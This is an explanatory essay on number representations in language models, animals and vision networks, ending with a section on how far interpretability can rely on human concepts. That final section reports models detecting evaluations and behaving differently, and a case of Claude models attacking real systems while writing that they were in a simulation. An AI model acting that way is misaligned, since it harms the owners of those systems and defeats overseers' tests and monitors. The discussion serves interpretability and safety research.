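Other models also have precise wave-like codes. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that detects combinations of waves. In most of the Llama, Phi and OLMo models they tested, it read the exact values of 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens. In Llama 3 1B, the vectors for 0, 4, 977 and 999 did not fit the general pattern. When the researchers adjusted those four vectors to fit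 it, errors in sums involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The largest OLMo model's number vectors show little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

Much the same team compared the models with one another in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). The distances between number embeddings were more alike across models than the distances between random word pieces, and the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers also pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct one. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Because the researchers supplied the correct answer, the result shows only that the pattern influences what the model writes. They call the codes almost perfectly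 universal, but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, which excluded the OLMo exception.

### Periodic patterns without usable remainders

The shared periods are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks, or spikes, in the strength of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included large models of several designs and older word embeddings, which record little more than which words occur together. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no concept of a last digit, had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours.

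Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder when divided by T, which for T = 10 is the last digit. They trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. At period 10, the probe scored 85 on a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, so it got the last digit right for about 87% of numbers. The probe scored 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. It was at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, although the LSTM's activity at period 10 was stronger than the Transformer's.

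Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. Take N numbers and sort them into T groups by remainder, so that for T = 10 one group is 7, 17, 27 and so on. The strength of period T, which they call Φ, counts the basic wave and the faster waves that fit evenly into it. It depends only on the average vector of each group:

Φ = N × (variance of the group averages)

If Φ is zero, all the groups have the same average, and no linear probe can do better than chance. But a probe can do barely better than chance however large Φ is, because Φ doesn't measure how widely each group is scattered around its average.

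Their proof places each number on a line at

e(n) = A × (last digit) + B × (number of complete tens)

and varies B, which changes the scatter within each group but not the distances between the averages. The table shows what happens to five numbers when A = 1.

| Number | Position if B = 0.005 | Position if B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 17 | 7.005 | 27 |
| 18 | 8.005 | 28 |
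| 997 | 7.495 | 1,987 |

Φ is the same in both columns, but how well a linear probe can identify the last digit depends on B. With the small B, every number up to 999 that ends in 7 lies between 7 and 7.5, and those ending in 8 start at 8, so a probe can separate all ten groups perfectly. With the large B, the numbers lie in their ordinary order with a gap after every ten. A linear probe for ten groups can cut this line into at most ten stretches, and it assigns one last digit to each. Almost every stretch contains all the digits equally often, so the probe can't be right for more than 10.9% of the numbers.

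The LSTM resembles the second column, though in many more dimensions. Its groups have different averages but overlap because they vary so much in some directions. Making the network shallower didn't help, but adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, raised its score to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. So the text contained the information, and the network's design determined whether the network represented it in a usable form.

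The theorem limits only linear probes. A person who knew the rule could still work out each number's last digit from its position in the second column. Linear readability is a sensible standard for a language model because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. But a model whose vectors fail the linear test could still recover the digit in several steps.

### What the training data contributes

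Fu and colleagues also trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the text, each missing one source of information about numbers, and the spikes appeared every time.

| Training text | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers in view at once | 77 |
| At most 64 tokens in view | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53 |
| Only 1 number in view | 45 |
| Only 2 tokens in view | 41 |
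| Numbers exchanged for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | chance |

A model that never saw two numbers together still learned a good deal about last digits, so the surrounding words must carry some of the information. Prices, ages and page numbers probably tend to end in different digits. The rest comes from seeing other numbers. Fu and colleagues later trained two of these models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, and the one that had learned from the unaltered text improved faster than the one that had learned from random replacements. That fits the idea that readable remainders help with arithmetic, though the second model had also missed everything else the unaltered text could teach it about numbers.

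Models can also learn the circles from arithmetic alone, but only if the task involves remainders. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. To add 123,456 and 654,789, the model must compute 456 + 789 = 1,245, write 245 and carry one. Every token of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000, and periods such as 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 exactly because it equals 2³ × 5³. Two training algorithms both produced nearly perfect scores at these periods.

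When every number and sum was below 1,000, and so a single token, the representations varied with the training algorithm and the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The scores stayed near zero. With one algorithm, the network learned to solve new sums from one seed but not from the other. These sums never wrap around to zero, so they favour no particular period. A text-trained model such as Llama still has circles for single-token numbers because it has learned about those numbers from text and from longer numbers.

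The base of the numerals determines which periods appear. Fu and colleagues trained more models on six-digit addition in three bases. Probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base ten, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base fifteen. In base sixteen they could not recover any remainders, and the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies.

Fu and colleagues explain this by the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 7, so a network can find the last digit by solving two smaller problems. Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Sixteen, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, can't be split this way because its factors aren't independent. The theorem explains why the smaller periods appear in the first two bases, but perhaps not why base sixteen produced no readable remainders, since the networks in the earlier work on modular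 addition learned circles for remainders after dividing by 113, a prime number that can't be split either.

### How circles fit with the logarithmic line

The circles are compatible with the evidence that models arrange numbers roughly by their logarithms. A vector with thousands of entries can hold both, and each helps identify a number in a different way. Suppose a model's estimate of a number's size is accurate to within 7%, and the ten-step circle shows that the number ends in 1. The size estimate is then enough to distinguish 61 from 71, because it is off by less than 5. Above about 70 the error can exceed 5, but the hundred-step circle can supply the tens digit if it is accurate to within 18°. The size estimate is then needed only to distinguish among numbers such as 271, 371 and 471, which it can do up to about 700.

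*Close enough?* (2026), a paper on errors in multiplication, describes a similar division of labour in 2024 work by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, in which one kind of layer uses slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and another uses fast waves to work out remainders.

Studies of the logarithmic line could easily miss the circles. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if smooth curves explained less than 20% of the variation in distances. They explained much more, so Cacioli never ran the check, but a curve can fit well and still leave a periodic pattern in the remainder. The study's numbers were also unsuitable for finding one, because 16 of the 17 numbers above nine end in zero and so share one position on the ten-step circle. Cacioli's check on the number of digits doesn't test whether models represent the value of each digit, so it can't settle whether the circles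 are there either.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's results still conflict with Cacioli's on whether models space larger numbers more closely together. The size component in Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula is evenly spaced, and in GPT-J it looked nearly straight from 0 to 99. They examined the output of the first layer, whereas Cacioli found the logarithmic pattern most clearly in the later layers of other models. The compression may develop as a model processes a number, or it may differ between models. Measuring consecutive numbers at every layer of one model would help settle this.

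### Base ten in models and people

Base ten is a widespread human convention, and a mind that had worked out arithmetic independently of people would have no particular reason to favor it. *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages* (2025) compares the numerals of 25 languages and finds that most use base ten, while three combine it with five and two have kept a base-twenty system alongside it. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models are therefore best understood as inherited from human notation. The evidence from base fifteen supports this directly for networks trained on addition. It is less direct for models trained on text, since Fu and colleagues did not train any on text with numbers written in another base.

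Llama uses base ten even to calculate with months, which people treat as a cycle of twelve. Like several other models, it represents the months on a circle. According to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, such circles arise because how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. But Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. The addition uses the same neurons and the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 as ordinary sums.

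They tested this by copying activations between tasks. Activations from a question about six months after August made Llama answer 14 in an addition problem, and those from 6 + 8 made it answer February in a question about months. Llama had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. For twenty months after October, for instance, its activations could contain 30, but it then failed to convert this to June. However, to steer the answers by changing only the circles, they had to exaggerate the changes tenfold, so later layers may also rely on something else. Someone who knew only that Llama represents months in a circle would have misunderstood how it calculates with them.

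The circular form is harder to attribute to people, because networks trained on modular addition learn circles without any human text. A ten-step circle also places 9 next to 0, whereas people comparing digits treat them as far apart. Decimal notation resembles the helix in that the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two every hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark make this comparison and suggest that both people and models use such codes for accuracy. This similarity in function is not evidence that the brain places digits on circles.

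Some of the groupings are familiar, such as even and odd numbers, which correspond to period 2, and numbers that end in 7, which anyone who reads decimal numerals can pick out. Few people have any use for the group 3, 8, 13, 18, whose members leave the same remainder when divided by 5. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that one model trained to multiply arranged the ten digits as a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. In that arrangement, 3 and 8 are at matching corners.

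Larger models also learn remainders that base ten doesn't make easy. In Fu and colleagues' small networks, probes for remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. In Llama 3 8B, the score for 3 was almost perfect, while those for 7 and 9 remained low. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 84 for 7 and 92 for 9. Base ten therefore seems to determine which remainders a model learns first or most easily, but it doesn't permanently limit the model to those.

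People also process decimal numbers partly by their digits, as the unit–decade effect shows, but the resemblance to models is incomplete. In Levy and Geva's test, Llama did no better when numbers differed in the hundreds than when they differed in the units, whereas people are quicker when numbers are further apart. The test couldn't reveal a unit–decade effect because the numbers in each pair differed in only one digit. A fair comparison would give people and models the same pairs, such as 42 and 57 or 47 and 62, and check whether models, like people, make more errors on pairs like the second, where the smaller number has the larger units digit.

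A model's judgments of how similar two numbers are can depend heavily on notation. Marjieh and colleagues repeated their similarity-rating experiment with the same numbers written in base four and base eight. In base ten, numerical distance alone explained about 78% of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings, and the number of differing characters about 11%. In base four, the figures were 34% and 37%. The numbers 63 and 64, for example, are 333 and 1000 in base four, which share no digits. An English speaker who had just learned base four might also be misled at first, but could convert the numerals to base ten and rate them as before.

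Most of these models learned mainly from English. Chinese and Japanese group large numbers by ten thousand rather than a thousand. Štefánik and colleagues leave open whether models trained mainly on those languages represent numbers the same way. If number geometry follows the numerals in the training text, a period of 10,000 might be more prominent in such models, particularly for numbers written in words or characters. Arabic digits look the same in all three languages, so the circles for 2, 5 and 10 should remain.

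## Why model and human number representations resemble each other

Language models, like people, order numbers by size, place larger numbers closer together, and group numbers by their last digit. This likeness could come from the structure of the world or of arithmetic, since collections contain definite numbers of things, and seven and five make twelve for anyone who counts. It could come from human text, from which models learn people's concepts and notation as well as facts. Or it could come from constraints that many learners share, such as limited precision and more practice with small numbers than with large ones.

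These causes can act together, but they lead to different expectations about systems unlike today's language models.

| Source of the likeness | A system that learned without human text | A system with very different limits or experience |
|---|---|---|
| The world or arithmetic | still has our number concepts | still has them, if it deals with collections |
| Human text | lacks them | has them only if it learns from people |
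| Shared constraints on learning | has whatever features the constraints produce | loses those features |

We can't tell which cause is at work from a model trained on human text, because all three affect it at once. Suppose a model places 3 and 4 further apart than 83 and 84. People write about groups of three more often than groups of 83, partly because small groups are more common in the world. They also round large numbers, partly because their impressions of large quantities are vague. And a network with limited precision would space common numbers further apart whatever made them common, as efficient coding predicts. Language models all learn from similar text, so comparing more of them doesn't help much, and learners with no exposure to text are a better test.

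### Number sense in animals and vision networks

Newborn babies, chickens and fish can judge roughly how many objects they see, even without feedback, according to *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites recordings from monkeys with no training in number, in which single neurons responded selectively to particular numbers of items. Human text can't explain these abilities. But people share an evolutionary history with monkeys and, more distantly, with fish, so studies of animals can't show what a learner without that history would do.

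Artificial networks that learn only from images come closer to such a learner. In 2012 Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network on 51,200 two-tone images containing up to 32 objects. It was trained only to reconstruct the images, without labels for how many objects they contained. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* describes this as learning by observation. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, some of the network's units came to respond to number and others to size. The activity of the number units changed steadily with the number of objects, as it does in some neurons in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain.

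*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises two later studies. In 2019, Khaled Nasr and colleagues found units that responded most strongly to particular numbers in a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels exposed the network to some human concepts, but these were kinds of object rather than quantities. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in an untrained network with random weights.

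In an early version of that work, Jang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, a trained image-recognition network, and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of weights that training produced but keeps their values, so some trace of training could have survived, which can't happen with random starting weights.

A unit can prefer a number without any learning if it adds up the activity of other units, some of which become more active as objects are added and some less. Here is an invented example:

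| Objects in the image | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that rises, then levels off | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit that stays level, then falls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of the two, minus 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The unit that computes the last row responds most to five objects, although neither of its inputs does. Such number selectivity is therefore easy to produce, and is weak evidence that a network has a concept of five, since an untrained network can have such a unit without using it for anything.

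The untrained networks also resemble brains less closely than trained ones. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, an untrained network's number-selective units mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and a third of them responded most to an empty image. Neurons in animals cover the middle of the range more evenly. The untrained units' responses also varied more than those of a network trained on object recognition. The network's design evidently provides a crude sensitivity to number, which training on images makes more brainlike. But Jang and colleagues note that AlexNet's design follows the brain's visual pathway, so a very different network might not start with the same sensitivity.

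### The problem of area and density

These networks, like people who compare sets of dots, might be responding to area or some other visual cue instead of number. Researchers can give 40 dots the same total area as 10, but then each dot is half as wide and the total length of the dots' edges doubles. A network that responds to edges would still be more active for 40. If researchers spread the dots out to keep their density constant, the size of the region they cover becomes another cue. No single set of images can hold all these quantities fixed while number changes.

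Psychologists disagree about whether people have a specialised system for number or estimate it from visual cues such as area and density. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave networks and people the same comparison task, with images that varied enough to measure how much each cue contributed. The networks accurately reproduced the human pattern of performance. This is better evidence of likeness than a handful of selective units, because it compares the errors that networks and people make on the same images. The two can be alike in this way even if neither perceives number independently of other visual cues.

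### A robot that counts to ten

People learn exact numbers by pointing at things one at a time and counting them, not just by looking at pictures of dots. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, imitated this with a robot arm that moved to up to ten objects in turn while a camera on its wrist took images. They trained a network on the images and the arm's joint positions. At each step the network predicted the arm's next position, and at the end it gave the total.

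With a tenth of the training data, the best version counted correctly 96.8% of the time. The researchers compare this with 60.6% for a network that received only images, but that network started with weights trained on ImageNet, which made it worse at counting. Image-only networks without those weights scored 75 to 78%, so the best version beat the best of them by about 19 percentage points.

The arm's actual movements contributed almost nothing to this advantage. When the researchers gave the network joint positions from the wrong trials as its prediction targets, it still scored 96.6%. They conclude that the extra prediction task helps by constraining how the network learns, not by supplying information about number. If so, an extra task that didn't involve a body might help as much.

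The network's number representations resembled human and animal ones in several ways. In one layer of 512 units, 144 became more active as the count rose and 140 became less active. A logarithmic curve accounted for about 90% of the variation in each group's average activity. The distances between the representations of neighbouring numbers also shrank as the numbers grew, but less regularly. A logarithmic curve accounted for 45% of the variation in these distances, and a straight line for 25%.

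The robot is therefore good evidence that logarithmic compression doesn't require human text, but weaker evidence that the compression comes from the nature of number. Small sets were more common in the training data, as they are in ordinary life, and efficient coding would produce compression from that imbalance alone. Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and suggest testing whether the network learns the same way from balanced data, which would also help separate the effects of experience from those of the network's design.

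People also gave the network the correct total for every training example. Those totals were ten separate categories with no built-in order, so the order that appeared in the network must have come from the images and the counting sequence, in which the arm has to visit a seventh object before an eighth. This sequence may also be why the network mastered small numbers before large ones, as children do, even when each pass through the data began with sets of ten. The image-only networks were partly right about all the numbers from early on, more like a person estimating.

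During counting, the network's activity moved around a circle by about 30.6° per object, compared with 36° per step on the ten-step circle in language models. At the robot's rate, a full turn would take almost twelve objects, and the positions for one and ten would be about 275° apart. The position on the circle tracked progress through the count rather than the last digit. Shangguan and colleagues connect the circle's period to the range of the task. If they are right, the activity of a robot that counts to thirty should move fewer degrees per object, with no special change at ten.

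### Number geometry and counting skill

Vision-language models combine a vision network with a language model, so they have access to both pictures and text. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on 10,800 artificial images, each showing 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. The models chose from twelve answers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The researchers also gave the language part of each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100, and measured how well its activations ordered the numbers and how closely they fitted a logarithmic line.

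| Model | Rank correlation with number | Logarithmic fit (R²) | Images counted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 77.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 77.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 27.2% |
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.17 | 20.4% |
| InternVL3 1B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 15.6% |

Of the seven models, the four that counted well all had orderly, logarithmic number lines, but the one with the best ordering counted worst of the four. Among the other three models, better ordering always went with worse counting. So an orderly number line is not enough for counting, though seven models are too few to be evidence that it does any harm.

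Linear probes could read the number of objects from early layers of the vision network in both strong and weak models. The strong models kept this information until they produced an answer, while the weak ones lost much of it in the later layers of their language component. The failures therefore seem to arise mainly when a model turns visual information into an answer. The study didn't intervene on the activations, so this evidence is correlational.

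The benchmark also shows how hard it is to control visual cues. In one set of images, the researchers kept the total area of the objects fixed, and the weaker models' accuracy rose from 20% to 32%. Each object covered 250,000 pixels divided by the number of objects, so the number could be worked out from the size of a single object. The models may have used that cue, or they may have found the larger objects easier to see.

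### Convergence among networks

The similarity between model and human number representations could be part of a wider pattern. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their project page describes images and text as different views of the same world, so networks trained on either should come to represent that world in similar ways. Their main evidence is that as vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart. If this similarity comes from the world, the similarity between number representations may too.

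In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. One measure of similarity was the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model that were also among its ten nearest in the other, averaged over all items. For unrelated models, this would be 10/1,023 on average, or about 1%.

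Other measures compare the similarities among all the items at once. Gröger and colleagues show that these measures can give large networks high scores even when the networks have nothing in common. For the same number of items, vectors with more entries produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this means choosing the best of 768 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

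To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.125.

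Before this correction, more able language models were more similar to vision models on every kind of measure. Afterwards, the correlation between ability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one global measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

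*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The researchers added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration. But the trend flattened as the researchers required the links' lengths to match more closely, and the same happened with neighbours. So the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but much less of it concerns distances.

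By this measure, the three arrangements of the numbers 1 to 9 compared earlier have the same spanning tree: the even line, the logarithmic line and the ten-step circle. In each, the shortest way to connect the numbers is to link each one to the next. Networks could therefore converge completely by this standard even if some space the numbers evenly, some compress them and others arrange them in a circle. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the wider debate. It ranks standards of agreement in a hierarchy, with the Platonic claim at the top and the neighbour evidence near the bottom.

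Agreement among networks also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that two networks could arrive at the same distinction even if no human concept describes it.

### Reality or the human record

People choose what to photograph and what to write in captions, and they build cameras to suit human eyes. Networks trained on photographs and captions may therefore be converging on what people notice and find worth recording. Both are full of separate, medium-sized objects, such as cups and dogs, that are easy to count. A system trained only on simulations of flowing liquids might have few things to count, and so less use for whole numbers.

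Defenders of convergence can reply that a wider range of data would correct this bias. A single system could learn from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as holiday photographs. Critics answer that people also built the instruments that collect such data and chose where to point them. Those choices do affect which parts of the world a model learns about, but the world still constrains what it finds there. For example, an astronomer who decides to look at Jupiter has no control over how many moons it has.

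*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It notes that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes every event produces a distinct observation in each medium, so neither pictures nor text lose information. This assumption clearly fails for exact number. The caption "a bowl of cherries" fits a photograph of 37 cherries as well as one of 38, and no amount of training on such captions will recover the difference.

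*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and calls for tests based on tasks. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling corrects for chance alignment, but it can't remove alignment that arises because both models learned the same human habits, since those habits connect the real captions to the real images.

Systems that learn by predicting an environment depend less on captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that such systems converge when they learn the same environment, but that their architecture limits how much they converge. This limit is a reason to think that shared constraints on learning, as well as shared surroundings, may contribute to convergence.

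The contrast between text and world is also less sharp than it seems, because the world leaves patterns in text. Karkada and colleagues show how such patterns can determine a model's geometry. They start from how much more often two words i and j occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Suppose the quantity calculated from these probabilities depends only on how far apart the words lie on some scale, such as the calendar. The researchers prove that simple word embeddings will then represent positions on the scale as a set of waves, with the slowest usually the strongest. The strongest waves form a circle if the scale repeats, as the months do, and a curved line if it has two ends, as a range of historical years does. The predicted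 shapes closely matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

The circle of months survived even when the researchers removed the data on how often months occur together. Many other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't tied to a season, could not restore the circle. People write more about skiing in winter because of the snow, so the model's circle comes from the seasons through text.

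The theory could also apply to number. If how often two numbers occur together depends on the difference between them, the theory predicts something close to an evenly spaced line with waves along it. If it depends on their ratio, so that 10 occurs with 20 as often as 100 does with 200, the theory predicts a logarithmic scale. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and places, but not which of these patterns holds for numbers. Researchers could check by counting how often pairs of numbers occur together in ordinary text.

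### Different causes for different features

Approximate number probably comes mostly from constraints that many learners share and from a world in which small collections are common. Animals, vision networks and the robot all have some form of it without reading any text. Human text may make language models' number representations more like people's, but it isn't necessary for the resemblance. A system that was far more precise, or that encountered large collections as often as small ones, might therefore space numbers quite differently than people do.

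For exact number, arithmetic explains why systems agree once they have the concept, but not how they get it. People supplied the correct totals to the robot. *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain* describes other networks that learned to count, including one that learned to anticipate a teacher's actions in counting tasks. Language models learn from text written by people who count. None of these systems had to invent counting. A better test would give simulated shepherds a reason to check that every sheep had come home and a place to make marks, but no number words or examples of tallying. If they regularly invented tallies, that would suggest that many kinds of mind discover exact number when they need it.

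Experiments with other bases and altered text indicate that base-ten structure comes mainly from human notation. Fu and colleagues compare the shared periods in language models to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately under similar pressures. The pressure toward periods of 2, 5 and 10 came from the numerals in the training text and the way models split them into tokens, whereas the pressure on eyes came from the physical world.

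## How far interpretability can rely on human concepts

Levy and Geva found the last digit in Llama's activations because they knew what a last digit was and could label their examples with it. In most interpretability research, researchers likewise start from a human concept and then search the network for something that corresponds to it. This can confirm that a model shares a concept with people, but it reveals much less about what else the model contains.

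### Methods that start from human concepts

Someone who wants to train a probe for deception must first decide which statements in a set of examples are deceptive. Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, requires contrasting examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines a common method. Researchers run the model on examples that show a behaviour (h₊) and on examples that don't (h₋), and subtract one average from the other:

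v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

They then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes its answer.

Automatic labelling requires words, and most methods don't measure how much those words leave out. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences and then tries to rebuild the activations from the sentences alone. The reconstruction error gives some idea of how much the sentences missed.

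Researchers choose which concepts to look for, so their successes are a biased sample. Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as sentiment, place and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. They argue that researchers have mostly looked for what they could already name.

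Suppose a model uses 1,000 features, 600 of which correspond to human concepts. Researchers probe for 50 human concepts and find 48. Their 96% success rate is the share of the tested concepts that the model has. But only 60% of the model's features correspond to human concepts, and that share could be far lower without changing the success rate.

The same bias can produce wrong labels. Some neurons in image networks respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher who tested such a neuron only on pictures of animals would call it a cat detector.

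Steering gives further reason for caution. Braun tested the method on a version of Llama 2 with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. It was unreliable for many of the behaviours, and worked best where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and the two sets of activations separated cleanly. Braun concludes that steering fails when a model doesn't represent a behaviour along roughly a single line. That is plausible, but badly chosen examples could also make the differences point in different directions. Braun also compared seven ways of wording the examples. The directions they produced differed but worked about equally well, so even successful steering doesn't identify one direction as the model's version of the concept.

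### Why deception is harder to find than a last digit

Number was easy to study because researchers knew its structure in advance. Anyone can label the last digit of a number, and researchers can create as many test cases as they want. Levy and Geva could predict exactly how moving a digit around the circle that represents it should change the answer. Fu and colleagues could tell when networks showed strong periodic spikes without usable remainders because they knew exactly what a usable remainder was.

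Deception has no comparable structure. No accepted theory predicts how a model should arrange a bluff, a white lie and a forged invoice, so no arrangement would count as wrong. People also disagree about which cases are deceptive. Even where they agree, several properties usually occur together, as in these remarks by someone selling a used car:

| What the seller says | False | Meant to mislead |
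|---|---|---|
| "It has never been in an accident" (the seller knows it has) | yes | yes |
| "It has never been in an accident" (the seller doesn't know it has) | yes | no |
| "I've never had to repair it" (the seller bought it yesterday) | no | yes |
| "It was in an accident last year" (it was) | no | no |

If the training examples resemble only the first and last rows, a probe that detects falsehood and a probe that detects the intention to mislead will both score 100%. Examples like the middle rows would distinguish the two, but only a researcher who has thought of the distinction will include them. A probe with that score might instead have learned some third property, such as the confident tone of a sales pitch.

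Harm is also difficult because it depends on consequences that the people labelling the examples may not foresee. A probe trained on their labels could act like the human simulator instead of the direct translator, and detect only what people would call harmful. Success with number is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will work for deception or harm.

A human word may also cover several things that are separate in a model. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, but the studies that Pierucci and colleagues review suggest that the term covers several properties. A probe can sometimes distinguish tests from real use by a model's activations even when the model's written reasoning hardly mentions the difference. Detecting a test, behaving differently because of it, and having an internal direction that researchers can steer also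 vary partly independently. A monitor built for one of these could miss the others.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which Claude models could reach real computer systems although their instructions described a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. The case suggests that "it believed this was a simulation" may be a poor description of whatever produced the behaviour, though it is not evidence of an alien concept and Pierucci and colleagues don't present it as such.

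### Olah's curve

Better models might have more recognisable concepts, at least up to a point. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes how Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected concepts to change as models improve. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable ones are harder to understand because they have too little capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and more familiar until about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

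The evidence for the rising part of the curve came from image networks. Olah had found InceptionV1, for example, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The falling part was a guess. Human level is also unclear for a system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others, so one model's concepts could be at several points on the curve.

The evidence from number partly fits the rising part, because the largest models learned remainders that smaller ones missed. People rarely use these distinctions in daily life, but mathematicians would recognise them.

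In a review beneath the essay, Daniel Filan objects that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People's own concepts are understandable to people by definition, yet neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. If he is right, a model could be at the top of Olah's curve and researchers might still fail to interpret it.

### Distinctions without a human counterpart

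Pierucci and colleagues go further than Olah, arguing that a language model may use "xeno-representations", their term for distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They base this partly on a counting argument, which defines a property of a network's internal state as any set of possible states and shows that there are more such properties than descriptions.

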